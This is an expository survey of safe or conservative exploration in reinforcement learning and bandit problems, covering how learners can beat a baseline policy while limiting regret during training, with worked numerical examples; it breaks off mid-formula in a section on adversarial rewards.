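# Learning to outperform a baseline policy while limiting regret during training

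## What does it mean to measure a learner against a baseline policy?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. It improves by trial and error, so if it learns on a live system, its errors have real consequences. Such a system often already has a working controller, such as a timing plan for a set of traffic lights or a rule that picks what a web page shows. The system's owners want the program to end up better than that controller without doing much worse while it learns. To limit the loss during training, they first have to measure it. Researchers do this in several ways, and whether a learner looks safe or reckless can depend on the measure they use.

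*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step the learner (textbooks say "agent") observes the *state* of its environment, chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. At a road junction, the state might be the length of each queue, the action whether to hold or switch the green light, and the reward the number of vehicles that got through. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions given the state, possibly with some randomness. An *episode* is a run that ends, after which the environment resets, though some tasks continue without episodes.

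The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*. The learner sees the whole state, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The learner does not know these probabilities at the start. In the simplest case there is only one state, and the problem becomes a *bandit*, named after the slot machine. Each action, or arm, gives a random reward with an unknown mean, and the learner's choices do not affect what it can do later. The learner normally sees only the reward of the arm it chose (*bandit feedback*). Theorists also study an easier case, *full information*, in which the learner sees after each step what reward every arm would have given.

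The *baseline policy* is the existing rule, which is available from the start and stays fixed, while the *learning policy* is the one that training changes. A learner uses the baseline as a *fallback* when it plays the baseline because it cannot yet show that its own choice is acceptable.

### Why learning costs reward

A learner cannot find out how good an action is without taking it. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a two-armed bandit to show what goes wrong if it explores too little. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.75. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, its single trial of arm 2 gives 0, so it plays arm 1 from then on and loses an average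 of 0.25 per step compared with playing arm 2.

The remedy is exploration, which means trying actions that look inferior but have little evidence against them so far. Often these actions really are inferior, and the learner loses reward by taking them.

In some systems, the damage from a bad action also spreads. Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, give the example of an inefficient traffic-signal controller. A better controller would benefit the city, but a replacement that performs much worse than the current one, even temporarily, could cause a cascade of queues that jams the whole city.

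### Regret to the best and baseline regret

Let L(T) be the learner's total reward over T steps, B(T) the total the baseline policy would have earned over the same period, and M(T) the total of the best fixed action or policy. Then:

- *regret to the best* is M(T) − L(T);
- *baseline regret* is B(T) − L(T), which is negative when the learner is ahead.

In most of the literature, unqualified "regret" means regret to the best. Researchers judge a learner by how fast this quantity grows. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner is failing to learn. If it grows more slowly, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero and the algorithm is called "no-regret", even though its total regret may keep growing.

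A standard example is the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB). For each arm, it computes the highest mean reward that is plausible given the data, then plays the arm with the highest value. It therefore plays an arm either because the arm is good or because the learner has little data on it, in which case playing it provides more. Foster and Rakhlin prove that with A arms, UCB's regret to the best arm is of order √(AT), up to a logarithmic factor, and that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(AT) on some problem.

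A bound of this kind also limits regret to the baseline. The baseline is a fixed policy, so it cannot earn more than the best fixed policy (B(T) ≤ M(T)). Subtracting L(T) from both sides shows that baseline regret is at most regret to the best. An algorithm with regret of order √T to the best therefore loses at most order √T to the baseline, even if it gives the baseline no special treatment. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) point out in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* that the bound guarantees nothing better against the baseline.

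Whether √T regret is tolerable depends largely on how good the baseline is. Suppose there are ten arms and regret to the best arm is exactly √(10T), the worst-case rate with a constant of one. If the baseline earns 0.1 less per step than the best arm, baseline regret is √(10T) − 0.1T, which peaks at 25 after 250 steps and returns to zero after 1,000. If the baseline earns only 0.01 less per step, baseline regret peaks at 250 after 25,000 steps and returns to zero after 100,000. The owner of a well-tuned system therefore faces a larger loss and a longer wait for a smaller gain per step.

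Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, describe a player in a repeated symmetric zero-sum game. If she keeps to the equilibrium strategy, she loses nothing on average, whatever her opponent does. If she switches to a no-regret algorithm to try to exploit a weak opponent, she risks a loss of order √T. A matching lower bound shows that she does suffer this loss in some cases, so it is not just an artifact of the proofs.

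A learner can keep its baseline regret at zero by following the baseline forever, so a useful guarantee must limit both baseline regret and regret to the best policy.

The choice of baseline also deserves scrutiny. Fixed-time traffic signals follow a preset plan, whereas actuated signals use detectors to extend or shorten a green phase. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) notes that researchers often test learned controllers mainly against fixed-time signals, although actuated control is the prevailing practice. Small or negative regret relative to a baseline that few cities would still choose is weak evidence for letting a learned controller run a junction.

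### The conservative constraint, and one example by every measure

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, invented a company called Zonlex to explain a different kind of limit. Zonlex earns money from clicks on its website. Its manager suspects that other page contents would earn more, but the firm needs cash for its daily operations and cannot afford to be more than 10% down at any point. Standard bandit algorithms, which experiment "wildly" at first, are no use to such a firm. Its requirement is

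L(t) ≥ (1 − α) B(t) for every t from 1 to T,

with α = 0.1. This is the *conservative constraint*, and α, the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose, is the *conservatism level*. A smaller α is stricter. The margin L(t) − (1 − α) B(t) is the *conservative budget*, and the constraint holds as long as the budget is not negative. Playing the baseline adds α times its reward to the budget at each step. An action that pays less than 1 − α of the baseline's reward draws the budget down.

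Dey and colleagues study a method that imitates the baseline and then gradually takes over from it. They use another measure, which sums only the learner's shortfalls. At each step, they subtract the learner's reward from the baseline's and count any negative result as zero, so later gains cannot cancel earlier losses. They call the sum "baseline regret", but elsewhere that name usually means the signed difference, so this report calls it *one-sided baseline regret*.

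In an example with deterministic rewards, the baseline earns 0.5 per step for 100 steps. The learner earns 0.3 per step for the first 50 steps, then finds a better policy and earns 0.8 per step for the remaining 50. With α = 0.1, the constraint requires the learner's average reward so far to be at least 0.45 per step.

| After step | Baseline total | Learner total | Required total | Conservative budget | Baseline regret | One-sided baseline regret |
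|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 15 | 22.5 | −7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 71 | 35.5 | 31.8 | 31.95 | −0.15 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 72 | 36 | 32.6 | 32.4 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 84 | 42 | 42.2 | 37.8 | 4.4 | −0.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 10 | −5 | 10 |

Baseline regret ends at −5, so the learner has beaten the baseline overall. One-sided baseline regret is 10. The learner violates the conservative constraint from step 1 through step 71. If the best available reward was 0.8 per step throughout, regret to the best is 80 − 55 = 25. A manager who sees only the final −5 would not know that the learner was 10 behind at step 50, or 40% of what the baseline had earned by then.

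If the learner instead earns 0.8 first and 0.3 afterwards, baseline regret is still −5 and one-sided baseline regret is still 10, but the conservative constraint holds at every step because the early surplus covers the later losses. A real learner can't choose this order, because it has to search to find a policy that earns 0.8. It can, however, build up a surplus by playing the baseline first. Each baseline step adds 0.05 to the budget and each step at 0.3 subtracts 0.15, so the learner needs three baseline steps for every poor one, or 150 baseline steps before 50 poor ones. A smaller α requires even more baseline steps.

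### An additive loss or a fraction, and when it counts

Guarantees differ in how the loss they permit grows over time. An *additive* guarantee caps baseline regret at a constant, or at something that grows very slowly with T. A *fractional* guarantee, like the conservative constraint, lets the permitted loss grow in proportion to the baseline's earnings. With α = 0.1 and a baseline that earns 0.5 per step, the permitted loss is 0.05 after one step, 5 after 100 and 500 after 10,000. An additive cap of 10 is more generous than this until step 200 and stricter afterwards. The fractional guarantee is therefore most restrictive at the start, when the learner has the most to learn.

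The fractional form is a weak guarantee over a long run when used alone. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that it allows regret relative to the best policy to grow in proportion to αT. Algorithms that satisfy the fractional form usually do far better than this, but that is because their designers also proved a bound on regret relative to the best policy.

The fractional form also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If we add 2 to every reward in the example, the baseline earns 2.5 a step and the learner earns 2.3 in the bad half. The learner now earns 92% of what the baseline does, so it meets the constraint with α = 0.1 from the first step, although its behaviour and baseline regret have not changed. A 10% limit is meaningful when the reward is revenue and zero means no revenue, but much less so for the hand-made scores that many control tasks use.

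One formula can cover both forms. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, starts the budget at a reserve R ≥ 0 and requires R + L(t) − (1 − α) B(t) ≥ 0 at every t. Setting R to zero gives the conservative constraint, while a positive R also allows a shortfall of up to R beyond the allowed fraction. The learner in the 100-step example would need a reserve of 7.5, the furthest its budget falls below zero without one.

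How strict the limit is also depends on when it applies. If it applies only at the end, the learner in the example passes easily, with 55 against a required 45. If it applies at every step, as Zonlex needs, the learner fails for 71 steps. A limit on each episode is stricter still. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires that the expected reward not fall much below the baseline's in any single episode, so a surplus from earlier episodes cannot make up for a bad one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each action's expected reward to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's in that round. Under such a rule, even the reversed learner, with its large early surplus, would fail 50 times.

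Whether to limit the running total or the loss in each case depends on whether later gains can make up for earlier losses. With revenue they mostly can, as long as the firm stays solvent, so a limit on the running total is reasonable. But a patient harmed by an experimental treatment gains nothing when later treatments succeed, so in medicine a limit on each case is closer to what people care about.

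### When rewards are random

With random rewards a guarantee can refer to the rewards the learner actually received or to their means. Realised reward looks like the honest choice, but a limit on it can be impossible to keep. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that even the optimal policy can break such a limit through bad luck. To allow for luck one would have to add slack of order √t, and the limit would grow looser as time went on. (They also found the constraint harder to state when actions affect later states, since the learner may then stand where the baseline would never have taken it.)

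A constraint on realised rewards can often fail by chance, even when the learner follows the baseline policy exactly. Suppose the baseline policy's reward at each step is 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin flip, and the learner is a second, independent run of the same policy. At the first step, there is a 1/4 chance that the baseline's run gets 1 and the learner's gets 0, which already violates the constraint. After 100 steps, the learner's total is below 90% of the baseline's in more than a fifth of cases.

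For this reason Wu and colleagues, in their main results for random rewards, replace each reward with the mean of the arm that produced it, and Cheng likewise limits conditional means rather than every noisy path of rewards. A limit on realised reward can work in special settings. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, require that the baseline's mean reward minus the reward received, summed over all pulls so far, never exceed a budget. Their learner is experimenting to identify the best arm and may stop. Each pull adds at most the baseline's mean reward to the sum, so the learner can always stay within the budget by stopping in time, which a controller that must keep running a junction cannot do.

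Under the one-sided measure, a policy can have positive expected regret against itself. Dey and colleagues define the measure by comparing rewards step by step between two trajectories, one from each policy. If both trajectories are independent runs of the coin-flip policy, a step contributes 1 when the baseline's coin gives a reward and the learner's does not, which happens with probability 1/4, and otherwise contributes 0. The baseline's expected regret against itself is therefore 1/4 per step, or 25 over 100 steps, whereas the signed measure correctly averages zero.

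Comparing the learner's reward with the baseline's *mean* does not help. For the fair coin, the shortfall is then 0.5 half of the time, which again averages 1/4. Nouli and colleagues show that even an arm better than the baseline adds to the one-sided shortfall. If rewards are 0 or 1, the baseline has mean m, and the arm has a higher mean p, then the expected signed shortfall per pull is m − p, which is negative and therefore a gain. The expected one-sided shortfall is m(1 − p), which is positive unless p is 1. With m = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the learner gains 0.3 per pull on average, but the one-sided shortfall still grows by 0.1.

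The artefact disappears if one subtracts mean rewards before discarding the negative differences. One-sided figures computed without averaging first can still rank two methods on the same task, provided noise affects both in the same way. They do not show how far either method fell below the baseline, and it may be impossible for any policy to reach zero.

Even a limit on means leaves some randomness, because the learner's choices depend on the noisy rewards it has seen, so two runs of the same algorithm can lead to different actions. A guarantee *in expectation* averages over runs. Suppose the learner finishes 12 ahead of the baseline in nine runs out of ten and 100 behind in the tenth. Expected baseline regret is −0.8, so the guarantee holds despite the large loss in the tenth run. Under a *high-probability guarantee*, the limit holds except with a small chance δ chosen in advance, but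 the loss in the exceptional runs can be arbitrarily large as far as the guarantee is concerned.

When rewards cannot be negative, a high-probability guarantee with a slightly stricter limit also gives a guarantee in expectation. Wu and colleagues run their algorithm over n steps with δ = 1/n and replace α with α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ). The constraint then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so the expected reward is at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′) = 1 − α of the baseline's. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, α′ is about 0.0991. A guarantee in expectation does not give a high-probability one, because, as the ten runs show, a good average does not imply that most runs, let alone nearly all, stay within a limit at every step.

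Published guarantees combine these choices differently, so the size of the bound alone is not enough to rank them. Hu and colleagues limit an additive loss, in expectation, at any horizon T that does not depend on the data. The main theorem of Wu and colleagues limits a fractional loss, with high probability, at all times at once. Over a long run, the first guarantee permits a much smaller average loss, but only the second would assure Zonlex's manager that, with probability at least 1 − δ, mean earnings to date will not drop below the floor in any month.

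## How can a learner explore without falling far below a default action?

Zonlex's manager needs a learner that satisfies the conservative constraint while it tries new page contents. When the baseline policy is a single bandit arm, the *default arm*, the learner can build up a conservative budget by playing that arm, then use the budget to try other arms. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, implements this idea. The learner does not know the other arms' mean rewards, so it does not know how much budget it has left and has to act on an estimate that is almost certainly too low.

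### Confidence bounds and the budget test

Suppose the learner has tried an arm s times and received an average reward of m. The arm's true mean probably lies near m, and more trials narrow the range. With K arms besides the default, the simpler of two formulas in the paper gives each arm a *confidence interval* from m − w to m + w, where

w = √(2 ln(K s³/δ) / s).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals of all K arms contain the true means at every step. UCB chooses an arm using the top of each interval, the upper confidence bound. The bottom is the *lower confidence bound*, a cautious estimate of the arm's mean. If K = 4 and δ = 1/10,000, w is about 4.6 after one trial, 0.70 after 100 and 0.09 after 10,000. These intervals are wide for means between 0 and 1 because the formula allows for noise with a standard deviation of up to one. Since no mean is below zero, the learner raises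 any negative lower bound to zero.

At each step t, Conservative UCB does the following:

1. It proposes the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB would.
2. It computes a lower bound on the budget it would have after playing that arm. It adds up the lower confidence bounds of the arms it has played so far, once for each play, adds the lower bound of the proposed arm, and subtracts the required total (1 − α)μ₀t. Here μ₀ is the default arm's mean reward. The learner knows μ₀, so each default play counts for exactly that amount.
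3. If the result is zero or more, it plays the proposed arm. Otherwise it plays the default arm.

As long as the intervals are valid, the true budget is at least as large as the computed one, so the constraint holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

If μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the constraint requires 0.45 per step. An untried arm has a lower bound of zero, so trying one at step 1 could leave the budget at −0.45. The learner therefore plays the default arm, which adds 0.05 to the budget each time. After nine default plays it has earned 4.5, which equals the total required after ten steps. Trying a new arm at step 10 therefore leaves the computed budget at exactly zero, and the learner tries its first one. In general, it takes (1 − α)/α default plays to offset a trial that the learner values at zero. That is nine plays for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01, whatever the value of μ₀.

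One trial gives too little information to raise the arm's lower bound above zero. The learner therefore plays the default arm nine more times before its next trial at step 20, and continues to explore in one step out of ten. With the values of K and δ above, an arm with an average reward of 0.6 needs 142 trials, and therefore 1,278 default plays, before its lower bound rises above zero. The paper's tighter formula reduces this to 48 trials and 432 default plays. If the arm's true average reward is 0.6, each play of it adds 0.15 to the true budget, even before the lower bound rises. Once the bound rises, the learner applies the new value to all its earlier plays of that arm too, so the computed budget grows faster.

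### What the constraint costs

A simpler plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the default arm until the budget can absorb the worst loss that UCB might cause over the whole horizon, then runs UCB without restrictions. Over n steps that worst loss is of order √(Kn), up to logarithmic factors. Each default play adds αμ₀ to the budget, so the learner must wait about √(Kn)/(αμ₀) steps. If the default arm is well below the best one, regret builds up throughout the wait, and the constraint *multiplies* the regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example.

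Conservative UCB spreads its default plays out and stops making them when it no longer needs them. Its regret is of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a factor that grows logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB and the second is the price of the constraint. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with K = 4, BudgetFirst waits for 4,000 steps when n is 10,000 and for 40,000 steps when n is a million. The second term for Conservative UCB is 80 in both cases.

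The proof bounds how often the learner plays each arm, assuming all the intervals are valid. Let Δᵢ be the gap between the best mean and arm i's mean, and let Δ₀ be that gap for the default arm. The learner proposes an inferior arm i only while that arm's interval is wide enough to reach the best mean, so it plays the arm at most about 4L/Δᵢ² times, as in ordinary UCB.

That leaves the default plays. Consider the last step at which the learner fell back on the default arm. The budget test failed at that step, so the savings from all earlier default plays, αμ₀ each, were smaller than the apparent losses on the other arms. The apparent loss on one play of an arm is the amount by which its lower bound falls below (1 − α)μ₀. Part of this may be a real shortfall and the rest is uncertainty. Because the learner plays bad arms only a limited number of times, and because uncertainty shrinks as trials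 accumulate, the apparent losses on arm i add up to no more than about 6L/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ). Dividing by αμ₀ limits the number of default plays, and multiplying by Δ₀ gives the regret they cause. Apart from a small extra term, this is

(6L/(αμ₀)) × the sum over the K arms of Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ).

Each fraction in the sum is at most 2, which gives the order KL/(αμ₀). The sum is much smaller when the default arm is nearly optimal and most of the others are clearly bad. The learner then rules out the bad arms quickly, and playing the default arm in the meantime loses little reward.

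No algorithm can avoid a penalty of this kind in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that any learner that satisfies the constraint in expectation has, on some problem, a regret of at least the larger of √(Kn)/7.2 and K/(51.5 αμ₀), provided that μ₀ is not too close to 0 or 1. The argument uses a problem in which every alternative is worse than the default arm by a small amount Δ, except that one may be better by Δ. To find out whether one is better, the learner must try each alternative at least about 1/(4Δ²) times and lose Δ on each trial of a bad one, so it loses at least K/(4Δ) in the search. If Δ equals K/(4αμ₀n), this loss is αμ₀n, which is everything the constraint allows over n steps. A learner that satisfies the constraint cannot complete the search, so it may miss the better arm and lose about Δn = K/(4αμ₀). This argument uses the constraint only at step n, so in the worst case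 a manager who checks the total only at the end gets no better order of regret than one who checks it at every step.

Simulations also compared Conservative UCB with other algorithms, using a default arm with mean 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, with results averaged over about 4,000 runs per setting. Over 10,000 steps, the regret of Conservative UCB rose further above that of ordinary UCB as α approached zero. With α fixed at 0.1, its average regret per step came close to UCB's over longer horizons. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, limits the loss against the default arm only over the whole run. It had low regret because it could explore freely early on, but it broke the constraint in the early steps.

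The theorem doesn't help much in predicting results over such a short run. For these five arms, with α = 0.1, n = 10,000 and the tighter formula, the constraint adds about 5,400 to the upper bound on regret. A learner that never left the default arm would have a regret of only 1,000. The lower bound is the larger of 28, for ordinary learning, and 1.6, for the constraint, so it doesn't rule out a better algorithm that respects a 10% limit with almost no extra regret.

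### Making the test less pessimistic

To find the source of this extra regret, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could compute its true budget but still had to learn which arm was best. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB, while the normal version of Conservative UCB had much higher regret. In their simulation, the constraint itself added little regret. Most of the extra regret came from lower bounds so loose that the learner kept falling back on the default action unnecessarily.

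One remedy from Garcelon and colleagues is to count the rewards that the learner has actually received. Conservative UCB instead assumes that every arm is as bad as its interval allows, all at once. After m exploratory plays spread over K arms, this can underestimate the total by order √(Km). Noise in a sum of m rewards largely cancels, so the total received is usually within order √m of the total of the means. They also let the learner choose the most promising arm among all those that pass the budget test, whereas Conservative UCB plays the default arm if its first choice fails. Finally, they consider a manager who checks the total only every few days, and find that the constraint adds less regret when checks are less frequent. They could not prove a better regret bound for their changes to the test and the choice of arm, so the evidence for those changes comes from experiments with synthetic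 and real data.

Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, removed confidence bounds from the test. Their method, GenCB, works with any standard bandit algorithm. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the default arm gives a known, constant reward. At each step, the learner explores only if its total reward so far would still meet the requirement after a next reward of zero.

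In the example with μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, GenCB must also play the default arm nine times before its first trial. If that trial yields a reward of 1, the total reward after ten steps is 5.5. The required total after twelve steps is 5.4, so the learner can make two more trials even if both yield 0. Conservative UCB would return to the default arm for nine steps whatever the first trial yielded.

GenCB satisfies the constraint with certainty, both for the rewards it actually receives and for their means. Bad luck cannot break the limit because the learner allows for a reward of zero before every trial, and the default arm carries no risk. The extra regret does not grow with the horizon. However, the method needs a default arm with a guaranteed positive reward. Du and colleagues can replace the constant reward with a random one only if the learner knows a positive lower bound on it. A web page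 that often earns nothing from a visitor does not qualify unless the firm measures revenue over longer periods.

All of these methods also assume that the learner can return to the default arm. Nouli and colleagues study a setting in which the baseline represents the policy currently in place, but the learner can neither play it nor observe its rewards. The learner can rebuild its budget only by playing an arm that earns more than the baseline. Since playing a good arm could rebuild the budget indefinitely, they also cap the total number of plays.

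### Actions described by features

A company with thousands of possible pages cannot test each one separately. A *linear bandit* describes every action by d numbers, its features, and assumes that the mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner does not know the weights, but each trial gives it information about every action with similar features. In the *contextual* version, the available actions and their features can change from step to step, for instance with the visitor, but they do not depend on the learner's earlier actions. If they do, the problem becomes a Markov decision process and the budget is harder to track.

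*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) adapted the budget test to this setting. Its algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of plausible weights that contains the true ones at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. It proposes the action that would earn the most under the most favourable weights in the set. To test the proposal, it computes the lowest total reward that any weights in the set give for all its exploratory actions, including the new one. It then adds the known rewards from the steps on which it followed the baseline policy. If the sum is at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned, it plays the proposed action. Otherwise, it plays the baseline's action.

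The regret of CLUCB is at most that of the unrestricted algorithm plus the regret added by each baseline play, and the number of baseline plays has a limit that does not depend on the horizon. The best action beats the requirement by at least αr at every step, where r is the lowest reward the baseline ever earns, so a learner that chose it in all m exploratory plays would build up a surplus of at least αrm. The real learner falls short of this because of its mistakes and its uncertainty about the weights, but both grow only like d√m, up to logarithmic factors. The surplus grows in proportion to m, so it eventually exceeds the shortfall, and from then on the test always passes.

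The limit on baseline plays is of order d²/(αr(αr + Δ)), up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and the baseline's. If the baseline is sometimes optimal, Δ is zero, and halving α roughly quadruples the limit. The limit is constant in T only if the failure probability δ is fixed. Theorists often set δ to 1/T so that failures become rarer over longer runs, and the limit then grows slowly with T.

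Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB on 100 actions with four features each, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. In 1,000 runs of 40,000 steps, CLUCB followed the baseline at first, for less time when α was larger, and its regret per step then approached that of the unrestricted algorithm. During the first 1,000 steps, CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the unrestricted algorithm broke it in a large share of steps, especially when α was small.

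### When the baseline's reward is unknown

A company that has used the same page for years will have a good estimate of what the page earns. A newer baseline may have too little history for a good estimate, in which case the learner must estimate the baseline's reward while limiting losses relative to it.

Wu and colleagues handle this by giving the default arm a confidence interval too. The default arm's mean enters the budget twice, once in the reward from default plays and once in the requirement. If the learner has played the default arm T₀ times and is considering a trial at step t, the two terms add up to (T₀ − (1 − α)t) times the default mean. When this multiplier is negative, the cautious choice is to assume the highest mean the interval allows, because a higher mean raises the requirement more than it raises the reward from default plays. When the multiplier is zero or more, the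 default plays alone meet the requirement, whatever the mean.

When α is 0.1, the first trial therefore still comes after nine default plays, even if the learner knows nothing about the default arm's mean, μ₀. The constraint's effect on the upper bound for regret also hardly changes, with the constant 6 becoming 7. In the simulation with five arms, knowing μ₀ made relatively little difference.

In the linear setting, Kazerouni and colleagues compare a low estimate of the learner's reward with a high estimate of the baseline's, and use data from baseline plays to narrow the set of plausible weights. The extra regret still does not grow with the horizon, but the regret bound no longer improves when the baseline is clearly worse than the best action. The learner also needs to know a positive lower limit on the baseline's reward.

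### A limit on every single step

If the limit applies to each step separately, the learner cannot offset a bad trial with reward from earlier steps. If the arms are also unrelated, it can never learn about an untried arm. That arm might give no reward, so the learner cannot show that the arm meets the limit without playing it, and the limit forbids playing it until this has been shown.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) gives a way around this for linear bandits in which actions can be blended. If an action is a mixture of treatments, for example, the learner can change the standard mixture slightly in a random direction. A small enough change cannot lower the mean reward by much, whatever the weights are, so the learner can use the full gap between the baseline's reward and the limit to explore at every step. The results show which larger changes are safe. The algorithm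 then plays the action that looks best, provided that its lower confidence bound is above the limit. A learner that meets the limit at every step also meets it in total, so this guarantee implies the conservative constraint, as long as the failure probabilities of the individual steps add up to no more than δ.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) reduced the number of baseline-like plays over T steps from order √T to order log T. Its learner plays randomised versions of the baseline until it has enough information about every direction in the feature space, then switches to actions that meet the minimum reward under all the weights that remain plausible. In one simulation, the baseline's mean reward was 0.5 and the minimum was 0.4. The early randomised plays had a mean reward of about 0.475, which corresponds to 95% baseline and 5% random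 change, and the learner stayed above the minimum throughout.

A strict limit slows learning here, because the size of the permitted change is proportional to α and smaller changes are less informative. When the baseline may be close to optimal, Moradipari and colleagues' bound on the number of baseline-like plays grows like 1/α⁴, so halving α can multiply the bound by 16. Their experiments used only two features, so they give little evidence of how the method would perform with a realistic number.

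Later work shares learning across agents or tasks. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of agents chooses one action together at each step, and the limit applies to the agents' average reward, so an action can satisfy the limit and still be bad for one agent. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* covers many tasks whose weights all depend on the same r underlying factors, where r is much smaller than the number of features d. For M tasks and N steps, the total regret is of order √(rMN), compared with dM√N when the tasks are learned separately. The analysis assumes that the features of the chosen actions follow a normal distribution, which the paper describes as restrictive once the learner chooses actions based on what it has learned.

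### Learning from comparisons

Many systems receive no numerical reward. A search engine or chatbot may show a user two results and record only which one the user prefers. Developers collect much of the feedback they use to fine-tune language models in the same way. Theorists call this kind of learning problem a *dueling bandit*. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) asked how a learner can stay close to a baseline when it has only such comparisons.

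They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has a hidden utility and the probability that a user prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their utilities. Users behave the same whether two items have utilities 1 and 2 or 101 and 102, so no number of comparisons can reveal which pair is right. But CLUCB's budget test requires a lower bound on the total reward of the learner's choices, and comparisons cannot provide a useful one.

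Deb and colleagues prove that copying the test unchanged can make regret grow in proportion to T, even if the learner knows the baseline's utility exactly. In their counterexample, with α = 0.1, each item has a utility of 0.5 + 0.225u, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The 0.5 is common to all items and cancels in every comparison, so the learner's set of plausible weights always includes some that make the common part zero. Under those weights, an exploratory pair would have an average utility of at most 0.225, while the test requires an average of at least 0.45. To make up the difference, the learner has to fall back on the baseline in at least 45% of steps, however long it runs. The baseline in this example is always the worse of the two items on offer, so every possible pair would have satisfied the constraint.

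The result applies only to the copied test. If the learner knows the baseline's utility, it can measure every other item by its difference from the baseline, and the common part cancels. The paper chose a solution that does not require this knowledge. It defines an item's *score* as the probability that it would beat the best item available, so the best item has a score of 1/2. Scores depend only on differences in utility. The constraint requires the total score of the better item in each displayed pair to stay above 1 − α times the baseline's total score.

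Their algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, proposes the most uncertain pair among the items that might still be the best. It uses the comparisons so far to compute c, the most that the pair's average utility can fall below the best item's utility. The better item of the pair therefore scores at least 1/2 − c/4, and the learner uses this lower bound in the budget test.

If the test fails, the learner considers the items that could still be best and pairs the baseline with the one whose utility relative to the baseline is most uncertain. This pair is acceptable because the constraint counts only the better item. Pairing the baseline with itself would also be acceptable, but the user's answer would be a coin flip, and the learner would stop learning just when it needed more evidence to pass the test. The chosen comparison provably retains at least half of the uncertainty in the rejected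 pair, so each fallback also helps later proposals to pass. The number of fallbacks has a limit that does not grow with the horizon.

In simulations with 50 items, ten features, α = 0.05 and 10,000 steps, the unrestricted algorithm's total score fell to 84% of the baseline's on average and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 steps. MaxInP-BC's total score never fell below 99% of the baseline's. MaxInP-BC had 1.39 times the regret of the unrestricted algorithm, and always showing the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC. A second algorithm, which doesn't require utilities to be linear, also met the constraint but had 2.69 times the regret of its unrestricted version.

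These percentages are averages over 50 runs, so single runs may have fallen lower. In the experiments, MaxInP-BC also used confidence bounds only 5% as wide as the theory requires, so the theorem does not cover the tested version. The constraint ignores the worse item in each pair, so it suits a search page where the user picks the better result and ignores the other. It offers less protection to someone who has to read two long answers, one of them poor, before choosing.

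## Can the loss against the baseline stay constant however long learning lasts?

Under the conservative constraint, the permitted loss grows for as long as the run lasts. An additive guarantee would instead cap expected baseline regret at a constant, such as 1, for a run of any length.

Theorists have mostly studied this stricter limit in a harder setting, where rewards can change arbitrarily over time. Conservative UCB relies on each arm's mean reward staying fixed, but visitors' tastes drift, and an opponent in a game may change strategy on purpose. To cover such cases, theorists imagine an *adversary* who gives every action a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm and everything that has happened so far, but does not see the random draw that determines the learner's current action. A guarantee has to hold for every sequence of rewards the adversary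 could choose. The "best action" is now the one with the highest total reward over the whole run.

Whether the loss can be capped at a constant depends on the feedback. A fund manager has full information, because she can look up the return on every stock, even those she did not hold. A website has bandit feedback, because it records clicks only on the page it showed. With full information, a learner can keep its expected loss against the baseline below 1 and still have regret of nearly √T against the best action. With bandit feedback, it can achieve both only if the baseline tries every action now and then.

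### Giving the learning policy a small share of control

Let R be the most that a no-regret algorithm can lose to the best action over T steps. With full information, R is of order √T, whatever the adversary does. Now suppose that at each step the learner follows the learning policy with probability w and the baseline otherwise. If the learning policy alone would have earned Q(T), the learner's expected total is wQ(T) + (1 − w)B(T), so

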